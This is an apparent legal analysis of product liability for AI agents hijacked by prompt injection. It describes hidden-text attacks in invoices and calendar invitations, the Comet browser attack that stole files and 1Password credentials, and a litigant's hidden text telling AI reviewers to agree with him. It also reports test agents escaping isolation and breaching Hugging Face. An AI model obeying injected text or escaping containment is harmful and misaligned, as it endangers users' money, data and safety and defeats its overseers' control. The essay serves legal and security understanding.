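# When an AI agent open to prompt injection is a defectively designed product

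## How agents are hijacked, and what the law means by a design defect

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as sending a message, buying a ticket, deleting a file or running code. Prompt injection is text that the agent obeys as an instruction even though its author has no authority over the agent. The text may be in an email, a web page or a calendar entry that the agent opens during an ordinary task, and its author may be a stranger to the agent's owner. If the agent then spends the owner's money or unlocks the owner's front door, the stranger is the obvious wrongdoer. But such people are hard to find and may be unable to pay damages, so the injured person will seek compensation from the company that sold the agent.

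In the United States, people harmed by an unsafe product usually sue the seller under product liability law, a branch of tort law. The claim that best fits a hijacked agent is design defect, meaning a flaw in the product's plan, present in every unit, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. No court appears to have decided whether vulnerability to prompt injection is such a defect. The answer depends largely on how the attack works. A weakness that no seller knows how to remove raises different issues from one that a seller could have fixed at low cost, and prompt injection has features of both.

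### One stream of text

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes a high-level goal from a person, splits it into smaller tasks, calls tools to carry them out, observes the results and revises its plan. It continues until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. A human checks on the agent far less often than it acts, so it may complete a wrong step before anyone notices.

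A household assistant of this type might have access to its owner's email, a web browser, stored payment details, the family's files and a smart lock on the front door. Suppose she asks it to go through her inbox and pay whatever is due. One message contains an ordinary-looking invoice in which somebody has hidden extra text, perhaps in white letters on a white page. People cannot see this text, but software that extracts text from a document still picks it up, as the lawyers Bush and Gray (2026) point out in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*.

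*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks an agent's work into a loop of six steps. The agent handling the invoice starts with the seller's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and the owner's request. It may look up stored material, such as last month's payments. It may then write out some reasoning about what to do next. The model generates a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and the details to use with it. Here, the call is to open the message with the invoice. Ordinary software carries out the call. The full text of the invoice then goes into the model's context, the running body of text from which the model produces its next output, and the loop begins again.

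The hijack happens at that last step. A conventional computer program takes in different kinds of input through separate channels, but an agent puts the seller's instructions, the owner's request and the stranger's invoice into one context, which the model processes as a single sequence. Developers place separators between them, but the separators are only more text. Nothing in the sequence reliably marks whose instructions the model should follow, and text in the invoice can imitate a trusted instruction. Wang and colleagues explain the effect in terms of attention, the mechanism by which a model gives some parts of its context more weight than others. In their account, a successful injection shifts weight from the seller's instructions to the injected text.

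Making the agent disregard whatever it reads would not solve the problem, because it needs the amount, due date and account number in the invoice to pay the owner's bills. Wang and colleagues call jobs like this context-dependent tasks, and they found that many published defences look effective in tests largely because they suppress the material such tasks require. The agent has to rely on the invoice even though it is untrusted content, meaning content that neither the user nor the seller wrote or vouched for.

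What happens next depends on what the hidden text asks for and on what the agent can reach.

- In version A, the agent pays a stranger. The family loses money and nothing else.
- In version B, the agent deletes the family's files, photographs included.
- In version C, the agent unlocks the front door, an intruder comes in, and someone in the house is hurt.

The weakness is the same each time. The losses are not, and American courts treat lost money, lost data and bodily injury quite differently.

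An attacker doesn't need unusual access to do any of this. Wang and colleagues collected 37 research papers on prompt injection attacks, up to October 2025. In 28 of them the attacker couldn't see the model's internal workings, and in 27 the attacker concealed the injected text, for example by burying it in a long document, encoding it or making it invisible. In 30 papers the attacker aimed to corrupt what the system did, mostly by redirecting its task or its actions. In only four was the aim to extract secrets, and in two it was to make the system unusable. Versions A to C all belong with the 30, and a seller would have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen them.

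### What else can go wrong with an agent

The invoice attack is an indirect injection because the attacker's text sits in content that the agent reads during a task. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system, which is mostly a worry for agents that serve the public, such as a shop's customer-service agent. The household assistant takes typed requests only from the family.

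A jailbreak is different again, because the user uses prompts to try to get around the seller's safety rules and obtain something the seller has forbidden. Someone harmed after jailbreaking an assistant has a much weaker complaint than someone harmed after asking it to pay the bills.

Agents also make plain mistakes. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes active files because their names match the word "old". To the family this may look exactly like version B, but no stranger was involved. An agent can also pursue the wrong goal without an attacker. In another of their examples, an agent sends out spam because its success is measured by the number of email responses it gets. Ordinary invoice fraud, in which a bill has a false account number but no hidden instruction, is closer to version A. An agent that pays such a bill has done what the owner asked, and she might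 well have paid it herself.

These distinctions matter legally because each failure needs a different fix. Better training might stop an agent from confusing old files with unwanted ones, but that would do little to stop it from following a stranger's commands. With injection, a criminal's act also comes between the seller's design and the owner's loss, which gives the seller a defence it would not have for the agent's own mistakes.

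### The calendar invitation

A documented attack is similar to the household example. Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI company Perplexity. On 3 March 2026, Zenity Labs (2026), the research arm of a firm that sells security software for AI agents, published two ways of hijacking it. Both began with malicious content in something routine, such as a calendar invitation. A person who opened the invitation saw a meeting time, but Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser* reports that the agent read the entire description. For the attack to work, the user only had to ask Comet to accept the meeting.

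In one attack, the agent then searched the files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker's server, while giving the user the reply she expected. In the other, it used the user's open session with 1Password, a password manager, so the attacker could steal individual passwords or take over the account. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, a fuller account of the file theft, reports that the attack took under a minute and that Comet generated internal safety warnings while it was running. The agent had no safe way to abort once it had begun, so the data left the machine despite the warnings.

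Zenity traced the problem to three causes: the agent poorly separated the user's commands from untrusted input, it had unrestricted access to local files, and it could read them without the user's approval. The first is a problem with language models in general, but the other two were choices about this browser, so a claimant's lawyer would start with them.

Zenity reported the flaw in October 2025 and Perplexity issued a patch in January 2026, but the researchers got round it by changing the form of the file path, according to *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files* (Jungco, 2026). A second patch, in February, restricted the browser's access to local files and closed the route they had used. 1Password also added a setting. In *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, Hall and Sen (2026) told customers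 how to switch off automatic sign-in and advised them to lock the extension when browsing untrusted content. They stressed that the attack broke none of 1Password's own security, since the agent could do only what a signed-in user could do. That is true, but it offers signed-in users little protection, and the setting helps only customers who learn about it and change it.

Zenity describes credentials leaking "in a lab setting" and reports no victims. A machine-written entry in an OECD database, *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft*, classifies the episode as an incident that led to direct harm, but the only event it cites is the demonstration. The Comet case is good evidence that the attack worked on a product people were using, but it doesn't show how often criminals have tried it.

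Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, called the flaw "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems" and denied that it was a bug. Zenity has a commercial interest in that view because it sells protection against such attacks, but OpenAI, which sells agents, took much the same view. CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* reports OpenAI's statement in December 2025 that a complete solution for agentic browsers was unlikely ever to come, although developers could reduce the danger. Even if both companies are right about the model, the seller could still be exposed to liability. Perplexity's second patch stopped the file theft by removing the agent's access to the files, which did not require a model that could tell a command from data.

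### Negligence, strict liability and the Restatements

American product liability law developed in response to earlier technologies. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) starts with the nineteenth century, when a person injured by a product could normally sue only the seller they had a contract with. A driver who bought a car from a dealership had no claim against the manufacturer. The New York decision in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) let the driver sue the manufacturer for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care.

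Mass production then brought strict liability, under which a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. According to Sharkey, courts reasoned that manufacturers were better placed to test their goods and could insure against losses or spread them through the price, while an injured customer could hardly prove what had gone wrong inside a factory. The owner of a household assistant knows even less about how its seller trained the model than that customer knew about the factory.

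The classic statement of strict liability is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965. A Restatement is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It binds nobody until a court adopts it, but the vast majority of states have adopted section 402A. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a torts casebook, prints the text. Under section 402A, a business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" is liable for the resulting physical harm to people or their property, even if the business was careful and even if the injured person bought nothing from it. However, the product must have reached the user without substantial change. This could matter where a deployer, a business that runs an agent built on someone else's model or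 software, has altered what it bought.

In 1998, the American Law Institute published the product liability volume of a later summary, the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. The institute regards this volume as replacing section 402A, though a state court that adopted the older section may keep it. The volume divides defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a hairline crack in the glass that makes a soda bottle explode. A design defect lies in the intended design itself. A warning defect is the lack of reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

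To prove a design defect under section 2(b) of the Third Restatement, a claimant must show that there was a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible change to the same product that would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost. The claimant must also show that "the omission of the alternative design renders the product not reasonably safe." This is a version of the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if the harm a safer design would have prevented outweighs the cost of adopting it. Some states instead, or also, apply the consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect in a foreseeable use.

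So "strict" liability for a design is less strict than it sounds, as Twerski and Henderson, the law professors who drafted the 1998 text as its reporters, acknowledge in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009). They write that the drafters of section 402A were thinking almost entirely of manufacturing defects, where a court can compare the broken unit with the plan without asking about fault. When large numbers of design cases reached juries in the 1970s and 1980s, courts had no such yardstick, because the plan itself was alleged to be defective. Many courts still spoke of strict liability but in substance asked whether the manufacturer had made a reasonable choice. Twerski and Henderson wrote section 2(b) to capture the logic of negligence, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented. They kept the words "negligence" and "fault"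 out of the rule so that courts attached to the older language would not reject it.

How far Twerski and Henderson succeeded is disputed. They maintain that in the overwhelming majority of states, a design claim gets to a jury only if the claimant offers plausible proof of a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey writes that this demanding requirement has not been widely adopted, and that most courts apply some form of risk-utility test. Twerski and Henderson are defending their own work, but the disagreement is partly about how to describe the law, because they count what claimants must prove in practice, whatever wording the court uses.

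### Which kind of defect an open door is

What a plaintiff must prove depends on which of the three kinds of defect he alleges. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which the CALI chapter excerpts, Tiburicio Ledesma's nearly new pickup lurched and hit two parked cars, and its rear axle assembly came apart. He blamed a manufacturing defect, while Ford argued that the collision had torn the axle loose. The jury awarded Ledesma $215,380, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury had decided only that some condition of the truck made it unreasonably dangerous, and not whether the truck deviated "in its construction or quality, from its specifications or planned output." Without that question, the jurors might have based their verdict on Ford's design, and in Texas a design claim requires proof of a safer alternative.

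The owner of the household assistant would also like to avoid that burden. She could argue that the seller never planned for its agent to take orders from an invoice, so an agent that does so departs from its intended design. The argument probably fails, because every copy of the assistant uses the same model and handles text in the same single stream, and nothing went wrong in the making of hers. CyberScoop quotes Stav Cohen, a Zenity researcher, as saying of the Comet attack that the browser "follows its normal execution model and operates within its intended capabilities." If that is right, the fault is in the design itself, and her claim is a design defect claim.

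She has a better argument within design law. Twerski and Henderson accept that some designs defeat their own evident purpose, and that courts can treat these like manufacturing defects, without weighing alternative designs. An assistant that controls the front door and lets in a burglar looks like such a product. The seller would reply that the agent acted on text it had read, as it routinely does and as the owner wants it to do when the text is genuine. Both descriptions are fair, and how much she has to prove will depend on which one the court adopts.

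She could also bring a warning claim, arguing that the seller should have told her about hidden instructions or about any settings that limit what those instructions can do. Under section 2, every kind of defect is judged as of the time of sale or distribution. A patch like Perplexity's in February 2026 therefore makes later copies safer but doesn't settle whether the copies already in use were defective when they were sold or distributed.

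### What courts have decided so far

No court, in the United States or elsewhere, is known to have ruled on whether an AI agent hijacked by prompt injection was a defective product when sold. The closest decisions and lawsuits concern other issues.

On 6 August 2026 the Connecticut Superior Court decided *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, apparently the first American decision to impose a sanction for a prompt injection aimed at a court. Matthew Elliott, representing himself, had put white-on-white text in his motions telling any AI that reviewed them to agree with his arguments. The judge noticed the odd blank space while reading on paper and withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically. As Bush and Gray describe it, the ruling rests on a litigant's duty of good faith and on the court's inherent power over its own proceedings. The court faulted Elliott for writing the hidden text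 but did not decide what the maker of a deceived AI system might owe to anyone. Bush and Gray also mention *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, filed in Massachusetts in June 2025, in which the plaintiff, who owns the injected system, alleges that a competitor used prompt injection to extract trade secrets.

Amazon has sued Perplexity, alleging that its Comet agent entered Amazon customers' accounts without identifying itself as an agent. The lawsuit does not concern the calendar attack. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* explains that the claims rest on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal statute on unauthorised access to computers, and expresses doubt that the statute covers this conduct.

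In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question of who is responsible for harm to consumers "wide open." It was still open at the end of September, when *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a suit against OpenAI over attacks by its own agents. That case may establish what an AI developer legally owes to outsiders. But it doesn't involve a hijacked agent, so even after a clear ruling, the household assistant's owner would still have to argue her main point.

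## Whether an agent is a product, and which losses count

The owner of the household assistant can lose her case before anyone considers the assistant's design. Product liability law covers products that a business sells or otherwise distributes, and compensates for bodily injury and property damage. The seller will probably argue that its agent is a service and that stolen money is not property damage. It may also rely on a federal statute that protects online companies from suits over what other people write.

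### Software as a product

Under the Third Restatement, a product is tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things can qualify if people buy and use them in a similar enough way, but services cannot. An agent is intangible, its owner probably pays by the month, and the seller keeps changing it after she subscribes. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that it is unsettled whether AI models and other software are products.

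Part of the difficulty in deciding whether an agent is a product goes back to *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms had eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that product liability law does not cover the ideas and expression in a book. But it accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product.

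The leading ruling on AI makes a similar distinction. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions within it. The judge was deciding only whether the case could go forward and had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling never went to an appeals court.

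Judges have disagreed about social media too. In 2023 a federal judge in California, hearing claims that social media platforms had harmed young people, examined the disputed features individually instead of classifying each platform as a whole. She held that some features, including age verification and parental controls, could be products. A month earlier, a California state judge handling similar cases had ruled that the platforms were not products, but let the negligence claims proceed. The Missouri Court of Appeals went further in *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), a suit over the killing of a driver, and held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. Ramakrishnan thinks these decisions may signal a general shift, but he still did not regard the point as settled when he wrote, after several more families had sued OpenAI and Character Technologies over their chatbots.

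An agent that obeys a hidden instruction by making a tool call is closer to the compass than to the encyclopedia. In versions A, B and C, the tool call moved the money or opened the lock whether or not a person had read any of the output. The seller can argue that only language was involved, because an attacker wrote words and a model responded with more words, but nobody in these versions was misled or upset by an idea.

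The owner would have a weaker case if the hidden text made the agent tell her that her plumber had a new account number, and she then typed in the payment herself. This would still be prompt injection, but the loss would come from her believing a false statement, and the seller could plausibly argue that it falls on the "ideas and expressions" side of *Garcia*. Agents that act without asking are therefore easier to bring within product liability than agents that only advise.

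Ramakrishnan also objects that "design" is an awkward word for much of what goes on inside a model. He accepts that the system prompt, which developers write, is part of the design. But the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, come from automated trial and error, so in his view developers discover them more than they design them. If an injury results from a tendency that better testing would have revealed, he thinks jurors should ask about the testing, and that an instruction to compare "alternative designs" will confuse them. Sharkey disagrees, arguing that a claimant can point to the choices developers make when they clean training data, set up the training process and test the result.

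The objection applies to only part of a prompt injection claim. The model's tendency to follow instructions in an invoice comes from training, but someone chose to connect it to the front door, just as someone chose to give Comet access to local files. The feature-by-feature approach of the federal social media ruling therefore suits the owner, who can identify the lock control and the payment tool as the defective features without proving anything about the model's weights.

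### Section 230 and the stranger's text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, so people usually cannot sue a website over what its users post.

A seller could base a reasonable defence on this. The statutory definition includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which fairly describes an assistant going through an inbox. The seller could also argue that the owner is suing over a third party's message, since the attacker wrote the hidden text and the agent would have paid the right people and left the door locked without it.

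Her best answer is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat, a photo-messaging app, had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo. Three young men died when their car, which had reached 123 miles an hour, ran off the road and hit a tree. One of them had opened the filter shortly before the crash. Their parents alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew it. The Ninth Circuit held that section 230 did not bar the suit, because the parents were treating Snap as a product designer, and Snap could have met its duty to design a reasonably safe product without altering anything its users posted.

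The boys' car would have crashed even if nobody had sent the picture, whereas an injection attack requires someone else's text. But the Ninth Circuit had already decided, in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), that the immunity doesn't apply merely because the harm depended on someone else's content. Two men had used a modelling website to find a woman whom they then drugged and raped. She alleged that the site's operator knew about the men and failed to warn her. The court let her sue, although the site's publication of her profile was one of the causes of the assault.

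*Herrick v. Grindr* (2019) supports the opposite view. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr, and hundreds of men came to Herrick's home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick argued that the app was defective because it had no adequate means of stopping such abuse. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held in a non-precedential order that section 230 barred the design claims because they depended on content another user had created.

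A hijacked agent differs from Grindr because no person chooses to act on the harmful text. The men who came to Herrick's door had read the profiles and decided to come, whereas the seller's own product turned the hidden text in the invoice into a command. The model also generated the tool call that did the damage, and section 230 does not protect a company from liability for information it helped create or develop.

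Much may depend on what the owner says the seller should have done. If she argues that it should have detected and removed malicious messages, she is asking it to police other people's content, which is close to what the statute forbids. If she argues that the agent should not have been able to unlock a front door because of text in an invoice, the seller could comply without altering or removing anyone's messages. This second argument follows the reasoning of *Lemmon*, and it gives a claimant's lawyer a reason to challenge the agent's powers before its filters.

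### Stolen money, deleted photographs and an injured person

Under the economic loss rule, tort law generally does not compensate purely financial loss from a defective product. One reason is that a buyer and seller can deal with the risk of disappointing performance in their contract, through the price or a warranty. Another is that financial losses spread widely, and courts worry about liability with no clear limit.

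The loss in Version C clearly counts, because someone in the house is hurt and product liability law was made to cover bodily injury. The injured person can also recover medical bills and lost wages, because courts treat financial loss that follows from an injury to a person or property differently from financial loss alone. The victim can be the owner or a guest who has never heard of the seller. The seller will argue that the intruder caused the injury, which is a question of causation rather than of the kind of loss.

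Version A is close to the opposite case. The family has less money, but nothing it owns is broken. A bank balance is legally a debt that the bank owes its customer, so a transfer out of the account damages no object, although the owner might say, as most people would, that a thief has taken the family's property. A court applying the usual rule would very likely call this pure economic loss and dismiss the product liability claim, however poor the agent's design.

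Version B is the hard one, since the answer depends on whether a photograph stored as data is property that can be damaged. Much of the American authority comes from disputes over insurance policies, and it conflicts:

- In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a power cut had wiped programming from a company's computers. A federal court in Arizona held that "physical damage" included the loss of access, use and functionality, even though the machines themselves still worked.
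- In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), customers complained that AOL's software had disrupted their computers. The Fourth Circuit held that data and software were not tangible property. It compared the problem to a forgotten combination, which makes a lock useless without physically damaging it.

These courts were interpreting the words of a policy, so neither decision controls a tort claim. New York's highest court considered a tort claim in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), after an insurance company took back a computer system from one of its agents and cut him off from his own emails and customer information. The court allowed him to sue for conversion, the tort of wrongfully taking control of someone's property, and saw no good reason to treat his electronic records differently from paper ones. Conversion is a different tort from product liability, but the same reasoning easily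 applies to a family's photographs. Lawmakers can also settle the matter directly, as the European Union has done by listing the destruction of data as a loss that can be compensated.

Alternatively, the seller may invoke the economic loss rule, which applies when a defective product damages only itself. If the photographs were in online storage that came with the assistant, the seller may argue that they were part of the product. *Saratoga Fishing v. Martinac* (1997) helps the family. After a fishing boat caught fire and sank, the Supreme Court held that the skiff and net its first owner had added were "other property", separate from the defective boat. Photographs that a family adds to a storage service seem similar to that added equipment, though state courts need not follow the case because it arose under maritime law.

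A plaintiff who wins might still recover little, because courts usually measure property damage by market value or the cost of repair, and family photographs have almost no market value. A business that loses its customer records would have a larger claim, but it would also be more likely to have signed a contract that limits the claim.

### Negligence and the gap it leaves

Negligence is the main alternative to a product liability claim, and it avoids the question of whether an agent is a product. The owner would have to prove that the seller failed to take reasonable care in building, testing or releasing the agent. The Restatement's test for design defect already requires similar proof, so the extra burden may be small. Negligence also covers conduct that is hard to describe as a design, such as poor monitoring of attacks after release.

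It does not obviously get the family's money back. Ramakrishnan reviews the old cases, including *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which accountants carelessly prepared an audit report and a lender who relied on it lost money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants. Ramakrishnan adds a hypothetical in which a stock trader's escaped parrot squawks plausible remarks about the market. The trader owes nothing to a stranger who buys shares because of those remarks, even if the trader could have foreseen it. Under the orthodox rule, a court cannot distinguish the parrot from an AI agent that defrauds people, and Ramakrishnan calls the result a "remedial black hole".

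He proposes a new duty for AI developers to take care not to create or release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts, such as fraud, if a comparable human did them. He rejects a general duty to prevent economic loss as far too broad. He also rejects a general duty not to enable fraud, because a programming teacher could then be sued whenever a former pupil turned to crime.

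Several arguments support the narrower duty. Developers have publicly promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and most people would probably say they have a strong moral duty to do so. The victims depend on the developer's care and cannot protect themselves. The developer also made the agent that did the harm, so it is more closely tied to the wrong than someone who only gave a fraudster an opportunity. Ramakrishnan finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim that an investment bank had negligently supervised an employee who defrauded an outsider. The dissenting judge pointed out that the loss was purely financial.

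But the proposal fits version A badly, because the household assistant didn't set out to cheat anybody. A human bookkeeper who paid a stranger because of a line slipped into an invoice would be foolish and perhaps careless, but not a thief. The attacker commits the fraud, so the seller looks rather like the programming teacher. The owner could reply that the agent moved her money without her permission, which might well be conversion if a human did it. Ramakrishnan's duty would help her only if a court extended it at least that far.

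His second proposal is more useful to her where the loss already counts, as in version C. When a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, he would let the case go to a jury without expert evidence of what the developer did wrong. One of his tests is whether the behaviour violated a user's clear safety expectation, as unlocking the door for a burglar surely does. The proposal would make it easier for her to prove carelessness, but it would not make stolen money recoverable.

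Some courts have loosened the rule for losses caused by hackers. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves stole the personal data of about 62,000 current and former employees of a hospital group and used some of it to file false tax returns. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court let the employees sue in negligence for their financial losses because the employer had collected the data and allegedly stored it without adequate security. But in *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets*, decided the same year, the Seventh Circuit applied Illinois and Missouri law and refused to let banks recover the costs of a data breach at a grocery chain. A victim of the Comet attack described earlier whose passwords were stolen and accounts emptied might therefore have a claim in some states but not in others.

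The seller wrote the contract, and its terms probably disclaim warranties, cap damages at something like the subscription fee and send disputes to arbitration. Under the Third Restatement, such terms cannot defeat a product liability claim for harm to a person from a new product, so they should not protect the seller from liability in version C. They matter most in version A, where the owner may have only a contract claim left.

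### Agents that nobody sold

The household assistant should at least satisfy the requirement of a sale. Ramakrishnan notes that courts long ago extended strict liability to businesses that lease their goods, and a subscription is not very different. An agent given away for free can also qualify if its maker does so to promote another part of its business. The requirement excludes a company that builds an agent and uses it only internally.

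The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 is a large example. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, the head of a security company, says that on 20 October the attacker used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. Segal doesn't describe a prompt injection, and the attacker may have used the tool as an employee would. The rest of his account concerns a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and "none of it required a model".

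Even if a hidden instruction had been the cause, product liability law would not apply to a tool that Binance built for its own staff, because nobody sold it. If the tool ran on a model that Binance had bought, Binance would have a seller to sue, but its loss would be purely financial and its contract with the seller would govern. Customers have little to claim in any case, because Binance promises in its *Security Incident Update* to use its own funds and an emergency reserve to cover all losses.

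The suits over OpenAI's agents have the same feature. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, the agents exploited an unknown flaw in OpenAI's systems, stole login credentials and used further weaknesses to get into Hugging Face's servers. No outsider had injected an instruction, and OpenAI had not sold the experimental versions to anyone.

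The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed the September suit that Kovacs reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

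The nonprofit also cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." This would be of limited use to the owner of the household assistant, because her seller could blame the attacker instead of the agent. The section still lets defendants dispute causation and argue that others were at fault.

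California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers the community at large. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, after assuring the public that such tests were under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major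 AI lab has identified.

An attorney general can bring such a case without proving that anybody bought a product or suffered a particular kind of loss, so a victory for the state would add little to the law of design defect. The allegation most relevant to a hijacked agent is that OpenAI made false public assurances about safety. A company that advertised its household assistant as safe against malicious emails could face a similar complaint, even if every victim had lost only money.

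### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could remove several of these obstacles by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The Act would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems, which it classes as products. It defines an AI system as software or another tool that can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions, which covers an agent that pays bills.

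The bill would change the result in version A because its definition of harm includes financial injury alongside property damage and bodily injury. The family could sue over the stolen money, and the economic loss rule would not bar the claim. The bill would also restrict a developer's ability to limit its liability by contract, but it generally keeps the requirement of a reasonable alternative design.

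The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senators were still pressing for new liability after the Hugging Face attack. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse of those models. Any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

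## The consumer-expectations test applied to a hijacked agent

Suppose the owner of the household assistant sues over version C, in which the agent unlocks the front door and an intruder hurts someone. She has a kind of loss that product liability covers and a fair argument that the agent is a product, but she still has to prove a defect. The consumer-expectations test seems the cheapest way to do that because jurors can apply it from their own experience, without hearing engineers compare designs, but courts have grown wary of the test for the same reason.

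### From comment i to *Soule*

The test comes from comment i, an official note to section 402A. Under that comment, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect, given what people in the community generally know about such products. The drafters wanted to protect sellers of everyday goods with familiar risks. People know that sugar can kill a diabetic, so a grocer who sells it is not selling a defective product.

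California turned this limit on liability into a basis for it. In the California Supreme Court's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), Ray Barker was lifting lumber on sloping ground with a high-lift loader when his co-workers saw the load tipping and shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a piece of falling lumber hit him. The jury found for the defendants, but the court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had told jurors that a defective design must be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use." It then gave future claimants two ways to prove a design defect:

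- The claimant proves that the product fell short of ordinary consumers' expectations in a foreseeable use.
- The claimant proves that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then fails to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This is California's form of the risk-utility test, and it puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which knows most about the alternatives.

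In California, a product that falls below consumer expectations is therefore defective, and one that meets them may be too. The court cited its earlier ruling that a jury could find a power mower with an unguarded hole defective, even though any buyer could see the hole.

In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectations test to cases where users' everyday experience is enough to show that a design violated minimum safety assumptions. The court's examples were a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight, one whose brakes suddenly fail as it leaves the dealership, and one that rolls over and catches fire in a collision at two miles an hour. In Terri Soule's case, a skidding car hit her Camaro near the front wheel, which broke loose and smashed the floor into her feet, breaking both her ankles. She blamed the design of the frame and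 the wheel bracket. The court held that ordinary drivers have no idea how safely those parts should perform in such a collision, so the judge should have told the jury only to weigh the design's risks and benefits. Soule kept her $1.65 million because the mistake had probably not affected the verdict.

Where the test does apply, manufacturers cannot defend the design with expert evidence of its risks and benefits, and experts generally cannot tell the jury what consumers expect. Experts can still explain how an accident happened, so the owner could call one to prove that the hidden text in the invoice caused the lock to open.

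### Where the test survives

The Third Restatement gives consumer expectations a much smaller role in design cases. Its commentary treats them as one consideration in weighing a design's risks and benefits, not as an independent test. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have abolished or restricted the test in favour of risk-utility. Critics call the consumer-expectations test vague and easy for juries to misuse, while supporters think it best reflects the aim of helping injured people.

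States that keep the consumer-expectations test apply it differently. California lets a claimant rely on either that test or the risk-utility test. In 1994, the California Supreme Court counted Hawaii, Arizona and Ohio among the states with a similar rule, and Michigan and Texas among those that had rejected the expectations test. Pennsylvania courts have followed their own rule since *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014), in which the state's highest court declined to adopt the Third Restatement. A claimant there can succeed by proving a danger that an ordinary consumer could not have known about and would not have accepted.

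The law of the owner's state may therefore decide the case before a court considers any argument about agents. In Texas, she would have to prove that a safer alternative design existed, however reasonable her expectations were.

### The owner's argument

In a state like California, she could argue as follows:

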